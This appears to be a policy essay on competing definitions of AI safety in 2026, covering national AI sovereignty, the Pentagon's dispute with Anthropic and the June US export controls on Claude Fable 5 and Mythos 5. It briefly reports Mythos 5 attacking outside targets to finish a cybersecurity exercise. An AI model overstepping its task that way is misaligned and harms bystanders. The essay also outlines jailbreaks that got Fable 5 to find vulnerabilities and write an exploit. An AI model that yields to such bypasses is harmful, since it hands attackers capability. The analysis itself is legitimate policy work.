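The model also omits the main benefit of a domestic backup, which is to make foreign AI less risky to use. In the formula, spending on sovereignty raises *S* but leaves the exposure cost unchanged. Suppose instead that a good backup halves *p* to 0.25. Even with the frightened government's *λ* of 2, the best level of openness returns to 0.4/0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6. A country with a backup can rely more on foreign AI, so independence in this sense needn't mean isolation. Singh and Sengupta's advice to India is compatible with this. They recommend that it keep importing chips and joining international research,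 but run AI for sensitive public services at home and have domestic fallbacks for critical work.

### How much independence a country can afford

Most countries cannot afford to train a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion for the largest models by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts, while Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI capacity, draws about 5 megawatts.

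Catching up with an older model takes much less computing power, because better algorithms halve the amount needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over three years, that is a reduction by a factor of about 23, before counting any improvement in chips. A determined state can therefore build something like last year's model, though its adversaries may already have a newer one.

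Large budgets haven't made countries independent so far. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it still depends on American chips, and it accepts American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend a much cheaper approach. Building enough domestic computing capacity to run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services would cost a country tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language would cost a few million more, and independent testing and staff training would cost tens of millions a year.

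A downloaded model is a backup only if the country can run it, and Kimi K3's developer recommends using at least 64 linked AI chips. The supply of open-weight models isn't guaranteed either, since the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese ones in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies and to encourage organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries. For security-critical work, they recommend regular practice in switching to the backup. A hospital could rehearse losing its AI assistant, as it already does for power cuts. Air Street Press objects that relying on Chinese open weights replaces one dependency with a more difficult one. That concern is fair for hidden flaws and future versions, but Beijing can't switch off a copy that the hospital already runs on its own servers.

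### Ownership, options and promises

Few governments seem to want complete self-sufficiency. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* summarises research and a workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held five days after the June order. It reports what experts believe governments want, which is weaker evidence than a survey of governments. These experts think governments seek sovereignty mainly to limit dependence, to stop foreign companies extracting their countries' resources for little in return, and to get AI that suits local needs. The memo suggests "AI agency" as a better name for the goal, meaning a country's ability to carry out choices that serve its interests.

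Shared dangers such as biological attacks and rogue AI agents have received little attention in these debates. After the order, people abroad focused more on the American "kill switch" than on the dangerous capability that had worried Washington. The United States might offer reliable access in return for safety commitments, but the memo warns that such commitments have little appeal to governments that put jobs and development first.

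Ito, who chairs the AI company Sakana AI, wants countries to have several AI options. A government that can switch between frontier models has less to fear from losing one, so threatening to withdraw it achieves less. This helps if an order targets a single company, but a hospital with contracts for Claude, GPT and Gemini would have no option left if an order covered all American frontier models. A second contract also doesn't help if the hospital can't use it in time. Tran uses the term "retained option value" for alternatives that remain technically, contractually and organisationally feasible after a country has committed itself to one system.

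The cheapest protection would be a promise from the supplier's government. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that it include published criteria for restricting access, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails. The European Union has already tried to get such a promise. According to Reiners, Roberto Viola, its most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign up to Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain alliance. His first request was for guarantees of access to American chips and models, but he returned without any.

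A written guarantee might not have been enough. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Countries can back a promise with leverage, such as minerals, cheap energy or a large market, but Stanford FSI warns that threatening to withhold them may work only once, because the other side will then look for new suppliers. Access can also require too many concessions. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects to the idea that Europe should accept almost any terms for American frontier models, including energy and permitting incentives for big cloud companies.

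A working backup is the only one of these goals that still helps when a promise is broken or a bargaining threat no longer works. Owning the company that trained the backup adds little during a cut-off, though it matters more if the cut-off lasts for years and the stored model becomes obsolete.

### Safety or protectionism

Critics suspect that much of this is industrial policy presented as safety. In *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker*, Omaar distinguishes building your own AI from dictating the terms on which foreign AI may operate, and calls both protectionism. Britain's plans for public computing favour infrastructure on British soil, so a foreign service with servers in Britain would get better access to government projects than an equally secure and capable foreign service without them. Omaar argues that a server's location doesn't guarantee its security, and that equipment on a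 customer's own premises can be more exposed to supply disruptions than a foreign cloud.

The US government makes a similar case. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg, an under secretary of state, imagines forty countries each spending billions to copy the same technology for markets too small to support it. He points out that the United States had no national maker of 5G network equipment, bought it from allies and prospered by building the software and AI that use the network. The comparison is imperfect because installed 5G equipment keeps working when its foreign maker loses an export licence, whereas a model hosted abroad can stop working at once. He also speaks for the government whose power to cut off access is the problem, and Reiners notes that Helberg doesn't address Europe's reasons for wanting alternatives.

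Protectionism is still a risk. Tanner and colleagues, whose institutions receive money from several large American technology companies, accept that countries often have legitimate security aims. They warn that "sovereign AI" can also shelter domestic firms, waste public money and help authoritarian governments control their citizens.

The best reply to these critics is that continuity of supply is already a safety matter outside AI. Losing electricity can kill people even when nothing was wrong with the electricity itself. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimate that 167 more people than expected died in Spain over the next two days, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300. They found no increase in Portugal and remain unsure why regions differed.

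Medicine is a closer parallel, because a shortage of a safe drug can still endanger patients. The Council of the EU's *Critical Medicines Act* (2026) describes a planned obligation for public buyers of critical medicines to put resilience ahead of price. The EU's medicines regulator, the EMA, calls secure supply chains essential to protecting public health.

The comparison with electricity supports a narrower claim than the independence view usually makes. Hospitals can't function for long without electricity, but many can still manage without an AI assistant. The case for protecting their access to AI grows as they give up the alternatives. Uninterrupted access doesn't ensure safety on its own, because a backup can be more dangerous than the system it replaces. The government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

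One way to separate safety from protectionism is to ask whether a measure would shorten an interruption or reduce its harm, and whether a foreign supplier that met the same standard would qualify. A stored model that hospital staff have practised using passes this test, even if the model is Chinese and runs on American chips. A subsidy for a national AI company passes only if the company's product would keep essential services running when cheaper backups couldn't. A preference for British data centres is harder to judge, since a foreign government may find it easier to cut off a service hosted abroad. But if the same American company runs the data centres in both countries and would have to obey an order to cut off service from either, moving the hospital's service to Britain wouldn't protect it from that order.

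## Safety as the state's authority over AI companies

A foreign hospital can lose its AI assistant because the US government has authority over American companies. On the state authority view, such authority keeps people safe. The argument is that the state must make the final decision on how people use AI, because AI may become powerful enough to decide wars and voters can't remove the head of an AI company. In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to enforce this principle against Anthropic.

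### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the models and had no technical way to enforce the policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these facts as undisputed.

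In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement, and that surveillance law hadn't caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts.

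That month's operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, made matters worse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military contractor, about Claude's role in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, began to doubt that the software would keep working in a war. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

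On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new term. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the Pentagon was treating his company as a danger to national security in the first threat and Claude as essential to it in the second.

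The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal notice arrived on 4 March. Michael, whose four-page memo contained the government's entire rationale, emailed Amodei that morning to say of the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

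### Why two courts disagreed

*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that the Pentagon had sent two letters that day, each under a different law. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, the sole power to review decisions under the newer law, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
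|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Any of these, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain |
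| Result | For Anthropic on nearly every claim | For the government, 2–1 |

The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference between the rulings. The California court held that section 3252 concerns covert acts, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. It was also judging much broader measures, including Hegseth's ban on contractors, which the government's lawyers conceded had no basis in statute. The majority in Washington held that a person can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. It had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of section 3252, the narrower law, Bot Mutiny reports.

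The two courts did disagree on the facts, however. The California judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) attributes the exclusion to the company's refusal to accept a term the Pentagon considered essential. Both courts could find support in Michael's memo, which lists the contract terms as the first reason the risk had grown and the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as the third.

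They also differed over how much control Anthropic had. Michael's memo warned that the company could disable Claude during a battle. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government didn't dispute this in California. The majority in Washington focused on future versions, which Anthropic shapes through training, and wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

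The majority treated ordinary safety training as part of the risk, noting that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. In the one such case the California court describes, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A trained refusal is a safeguard on the output harm view, but on the majority's reading it can be a way to "deny" a product's function, however good the motive. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could apply this reading to any of them.

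Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

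In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the exclusion during a military conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the September ruling left the exclusion in place. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would take it. Morse based the prediction on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive.

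### What a powerful state will tolerate

The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks power will matter more than law. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, written just after the February orders, he calls international law fake because nobody stands above states to enforce it. Disputes between states therefore depend on who can coerce whom. A few capabilities change what even the strongest state can do to others. Thompson writes that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.

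Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and Thompson takes the comparison literally. He argues that if AI is that important, a company that builds it and sets terms for its use is creating a power base that could rival the US military, which no government will tolerate. He concludes that unless Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. He grants that current models are nowhere near this powerful, so his argument depends on AI becoming as powerful as Amodei predicts.

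Thompson's claim is about what states will do, whereas Palmer Luckey, who founded the arms company Anduril, argues that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should regulate the military. Thompson agrees with Luckey but says that his own argument is "much more basic and brutal" and doesn't depend on any belief in American democracy. It would apply equally to Beijing and a Chinese AI company.

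Such a prediction gives Anthropic a reason to be careful, but it doesn't justify the government's conduct. A traveller who knows that a border guard will demand a bribe should carry cash, but the bribe is still corrupt. If power alone decided who was right, a company that grew stronger than the government would be entitled to set the terms, which is the outcome Thompson wants to prevent. He relies on Luckey's argument about accountability when he concludes that he would rather leave these decisions to an elected president and Congress than to "a San Francisco executive".

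Even as a prediction, the argument treats the state as a single actor. The California court suspended the February measures within a month, and in April White House officials discussed with Amodei how to work together on Anthropic's new Mythos model. The Pentagon eventually won in Washington, but only on the narrower exclusion.

### The monopoly on force

In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that the state should prevail over AI companies because it can't make laws, protect the public or carry out the people's will if a private militia can defeat it. Americans may therefore own a gun, but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun. Many people in the AI industry expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon. If they are right, Smith argues, a company that insists on full control of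 frontier AI is in effect asking to own a nuclear weapon.

Smith then imagines that one company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owner. The head of that company would rule the world, whether he wanted to or not, and elected governments would continue in name only. If several companies did this, the world would have several warlords. Smith is a friend of Amodei's and dislikes the Trump administration's behavior, but he concludes that AI companies have to submit to the state.

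The argument is strong against anyone who might own such a superintelligence. It is weaker against Anthropic's two limits, because the company was refusing to let a customer use its product for one kind of force and one kind of surveillance, not asking to use force itself. A rifle maker that won't sell to the army doesn't threaten the army's monopoly on force as long as the army can buy rifles elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and on the day of the deadline OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified work.

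Smith's argument would be stronger if there were only one supplier, because that supplier's refusal would then amount to a veto. The Pentagon had some reason to worry about this, since Claude was the only frontier model available for classified work until shortly before the dispute.

### Contract, property and tyranny

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, accepts part of the government's case. In an essay that Noahpinion quotes, he writes that it doesn't sound right for a company to impose what feel like policy constraints on the military, and that the military probably shouldn't agree to them. But the Biden and Trump administrations both agreed. Ball argues that the contract was at worst unwise, and that the rational response would be to cancel it and explain publicly why such terms are unacceptable.

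Hegseth instead threatened a designation that Ball says the government reserves for firms controlled by foreign adversaries. Ball thinks investors and companies will take this to mean "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". If officials can ruin a company whenever they invoke national security, its owners keep their property only as long as officials allow. He sees this as part of a longer decline into arbitrary government under successive presidents. He also joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

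This is mainly an objection to the government's methods. The California court similarly held that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish this one. Ball's concern about tyranny also exposes a gap in Smith's argument. A monopoly on force protects people from private armies but not from the state that holds it, and obedient AI could make that state more dangerous. Defenders of state authority can reply that courts and elections are the proper checks, but this is less convincing where judges defer heavily to the executive on national security, as they did in Washington.

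Governments could accept Ball's objection and still regulate AI companies. They already closely supervise banks under published rules. Examiners inspect a bank's books, require it to hold capital against losses and can order it to stop a dangerous practice. The bank can contest the order in court. An AI supervisor could similarly inspect a developer's models, test results and security, and order it to fix a fault. The developer would know the rules in advance, and no official could ruin it with a social media post.

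Supervision of this kind would separate the state's role as regulator from its role as customer. A bank examiner can close an unsound bank but can't make it lend to the army, so this approach wouldn't by itself give the Pentagon the contract it wanted. Supervision also depends on good measures of risk. Bank supervisors failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis even though they understood capital and debt far better than anyone now understands misalignment.

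### How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

Thompson and Smith both rely on the comparison with nuclear weapons. The comparison gets some support from the Zero Energy results and from Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, since no government can ignore who has such systems. But Amodei's remark was about selling chips to a foreign rival, not about whether an American company may own AI or put conditions on its use.

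A nuclear warhead also has no civilian use, whereas a model that can attack a network can write software and summarise medical notes too. Taking AI out of private hands would therefore sacrifice far more civilian benefit than banning private warheads. Smith recognises this when he compares AI agents to cars, which people can use to kill but which the economy can't do without.

AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Making a warhead takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which is scarce and hard to produce in secret, while a model's parameters are a file that can be copied. The US government's authority over Anthropic gives it no power over a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.

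Thompson's views on open models fit badly with the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. He argues that open-source models are safer in the end because the best defence against AI is more AI. Hardly anyone would make the same argument for distributing nuclear weapons. He could reply that wide distribution prevents any one company from rivalling the state, but the state would lose its monopoly on force more thoroughly if thousands of owners had AI as powerful as nuclear weapons than if a single supplier defied it.

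Where the comparison does hold, the historical precedent is legislation. Congress put American atomic weapons and materials under a civilian commission in 1946, and in 1954 it let private companies operate reactors under licence. That precedent supports public control of the most dangerous uses and licensed private control of the rest, but not punishing a single company for the terms of one contract.

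### Whether a company may limit a government's use

Better alignment techniques can't determine whose limits a military model should follow. Anthropic's two limits need different justifications. The limit on autonomous weapons rests mostly on a claim about reliability, and a manufacturer usually knows its product's faults better than the buyer does. An aircraft maker, for example, can set a maximum load without claiming authority over the air force. But the military may know better how much risk is acceptable in battle, where forgoing an unreliable weapon might mean losing soldiers.

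The limit on surveillance is also partly technical, since Anthropic feared that Claude would collect more about Americans than its users intended. But the main objection is political. Amodei thinks some legal surveillance should be illegal, and he has no more authority on that question than any other citizen. He can still turn down the work, because people can decline to help with a lawful government programme without claiming the right to stop it.

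Refusing work is different from supplying a system and then judging each use of it. Luckey asks what counts as autonomous or defensive, giving the example of an aircraft carrier stationed off a hostile country's coast. If the supplier decides such questions, it takes part in military decisions. Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of their limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policies. If Michael's account is accurate, the Pentagon had a serious complaint, because missile defence leaves no time to call a supplier for permission.

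Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the same point more generally. He accepts that courts must review claims about national security and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical military AI keeping control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the system will do. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the government.

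"Any lawful use" still leaves open who determines what is lawful. Congress passes the laws, but the executive applies them first, often in secret. Thompson acknowledges that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, has interpreted surveillance law aggressively. In practice, the phrase may mean any use the government's lawyers approve, until a judge or Congress objects. A supplier's refusal can offer some protection in the meantime, but little if a competitor takes the contract. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement was "safety theater", according to a leaked memo in the court record. Thompson proposes new legislation, which would bind the government no matter which company it bought from.

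### From contract terms to nationalisation

Procurement terms are the mildest policy the state authority view supports. The Pentagon can require "any lawful use" and buy from whoever agrees, which leaves developers free to decline. To address its worry about future versions, it could also require the supplier to announce changes to the model's trained restrictions, let the Pentagon test each new version, and keep the old one available until testing is complete. Terms like these address the risk that the majority in Washington identified, without excluding a company that accepts them.

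Emergency powers go further, because the state can use them against an unwilling company. Hegseth only threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, but the government used export controls against Anthropic in June. Such powers make sense when people would die because of a delay, but they are much harder to defend in a dispute over contract terms that both sides had discussed for months. The California court found no urgency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond.

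Smith's argument leads more naturally to licensing. He imagines a teenager using a jailbroken agent to design a virus and have a laboratory make it, and points out that the public can use such agents without a licence or central monitoring. A state could require licences for the most capable agents and leave ordinary ones alone. Anthropic already does something similar when it vets organisations before giving them access to Mythos. Under a public system, the state would decide who qualifies, and a rejected applicant could appeal to somebody other than the company.

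Nationalisation is the furthest step. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, has warned that Silicon Valley will bring about nationalisation if it takes people's office jobs and also refuses to serve the military. Smith expects any state to try to seize control of frontier AI in some form once it becomes a weapon of mass destruction. State ownership would remove the private rival that he and Thompson fear. But no outside supplier could then refuse to build a surveillance system for the government, so courts, legislators and the state's own employees would have to protect against misuse.

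## How each definition judges the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5

The US export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026. People who define AI safety differently can start from largely the same facts and still disagree about whether the controls made anyone safer.

### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted security partners. A week earlier, President Trump had issued an executive order inviting developers to show new models to the government before release. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times, and a source close to the company said the officials didn't object.

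The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also stressed that the cyber capabilities of every frontier model worried him, including other companies' models.

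At 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The models stayed up, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times (2026), required a licence to export the models to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had blocked all users.

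David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Amodei refused that day to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The White House may have had a second motive. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

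Security executives objected within two days. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, led an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and by 19 June it had more than 170 signatures.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to work on a voluntary, industry-wide testing standard.

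### How much the jailbreak released

Under the output-based definition of safety, the order was justified only if the jailbreak gave users harmful help they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Anthropic's tests suggest that it didn't. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

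Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back on sale. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response "way out of line" with it. But Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports no results from that evaluation.

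Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily people can find the technique. Anthropic describes this technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, so it would score high for ease and low for added capability. An administration official said that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't reach Mythos's level. That is a fair point about the capability that Fable 5's safeguards restrict, but the jailbreak gave access to far less than that.

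Officials could have pointed to a more worrying result, which Anthropic disclosed on the day of release. In a brief testing window before the launch, Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. A finished one would have given the public something close to Mythos 5.

A jailbreak of Fable 5 does not explain the ban on Mythos 5, because Mythos 5's users already had the cyber safeguards lifted. The danger from Mythos 5 depended on who used it, so the suspicion about a China-linked group matters much more than the jailbreak. Some weeks before the order, the White House had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access. The source close to Anthropic said this was a global telecoms company, and that Anthropic had revoked its access without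 needing the threat.

### The cost of switching the models off

On the broad harm view, the losses from the shutdown also count. Earlier in June, Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, as saying that many companies had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences before attackers caught up. The British MP Alistair Carns wrote that British hospitals had been piloting "the most advanced AI model on the planet" when a foreign government switched it off, as CXM (2026) reports.

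Nobody has put a figure on these losses, but they were probably modest, since few people could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days and Anthropic's older models stayed available. The possible benefit was small too. Suppose the shutdown cost users $50 million and a serious cyberattack would have cost $5 billion. The order would then have reduced expected harm only if it made such an attack more than one percentage point less likely. If weaker models could already do what the jailbreak allowed, the order made almost no difference to the likelihood of an attack.

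Officials didn't have time to check that on 12 June, although Anthropic had told them about the other models. A pause of a day or two while testers compared them would be much easier to defend on these grounds than one of eighteen days.

Some harms could outlast the order. A cyber lawyer asked why any developer would volunteer a model for government testing if officials might take drastic action on results the developer considers wrong. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls on night vision equipment, satellites and encryption encouraged foreign buyers to find or develop alternatives. But he also writes that loose controls would let dangerous technology reach China and Russia, so he doesn't conclude that the government should have done nothing.

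### Why alignment hardly came into it

A jailbreak gets a model to do what the user wants, so it reveals little about whether the model has goals of its own. Nobody in the government accused Fable 5 of pursuing any. In Anthropic's automated tests at launch, the model had shown a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to Opus 4.8's.

Anthropic's later disclosures about its cybersecurity tests showed that Mythos 5 had a serious alignment problem. The June order wasn't designed to detect it. Anthropic's American staff could legally have kept running such tests, and a model that attacks strangers to finish an exercise is just as dangerous whatever the nationality of the person who started it. The order also excluded the company's foreign researchers, some of whom might have helped find the problem.

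According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Dean Ball speculated that people worried about extinction might welcome the order because it could slow AI development. A forum post, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, argues the opposite, that the government had singled out the company many people see as most concerned about safety. Both arguments are about who leads the race to build AI, and the order didn't forbid anyone to train the next model.

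When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reports. The technical change Anthropic described was a new classifier, which does not alter the model's goals.

### The order seen from abroad

On the independence view, the order itself was the hazard because foreign governments had no part in the decision. The European Commission said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". Britain asked for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph that it had "zero chance", according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. At the G7 summit that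 week, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models.

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed American officials' recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) quotes his warning that France wouldn't buy models from these companies "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". The European Union had to negotiate with Washington to regain access, although its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been discussing Mythos directly with Anthropic only days before.

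The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes the cut-off as a wake-up call and as proof that the much-discussed "kill switch" is real. In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), the law professor Théodore Christakis disagrees with part of this reading and agrees with Reiners that the order wasn't a deliberate move against Europe. Americans lost the models too, which supports their view.

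The events after the controls ended are better evidence for the independence view, because they were deliberate. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that in early July the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models while criticising Europe for lacking its own AI industry. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only after months of talks, and by then Anthropic had a newer version that the agency couldn't use.

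### A safety mechanism at work

Supporters of state authority can call the order a success. Officials heard of a possible danger, the company thought it trivial, and the officials' judgement prevailed within a day. Anthropic then built a new safeguard and promised closer cooperation. Other companies noticed, and on 26 June another developer said it was releasing its next models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

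Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models, and Anthropic's statement on 12 June said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. The dispute was therefore about how the state had used its authority, and some supporters of that authority also have reason to be dissatisfied. Kessler confirmed that the order had no interagency review. An ordinary export licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but a private letter to one company doesn't have to.

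### Sorting users by nationality

Under export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. A citizen running a ransomware gang from Ohio could have used the same jailbreak without breaching the order, while a Canadian engineer repairing Fable 5's safeguards in San Francisco would have needed a licence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that such controls could keep out the researchers needed to fix the problem.

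Nationality does matter for some dangers. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). One of the two rules he cited addresses that risk. But the risk doesn't explain a ban on Britons and Canadians. Anthropic also already prohibited use from within China, and a spy willing to lie about his location to get around that would lie about his nationality too.

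The best reply is that export law was the power officials had available. Trump had just ruled out mandatory licensing, and Congress had set up no procedure for recalling a model. A private letter under export law takes effect at once, without public consultation. It applies to foreigners because the law covers exports, so officials needn't have believed that Americans were harmless. They had first asked Anthropic to take both models down for everyone. The order had that effect only because Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from foreigners. With a reliable nationality check, the company could have kept serving Americans, including any who knew the jailbreak.

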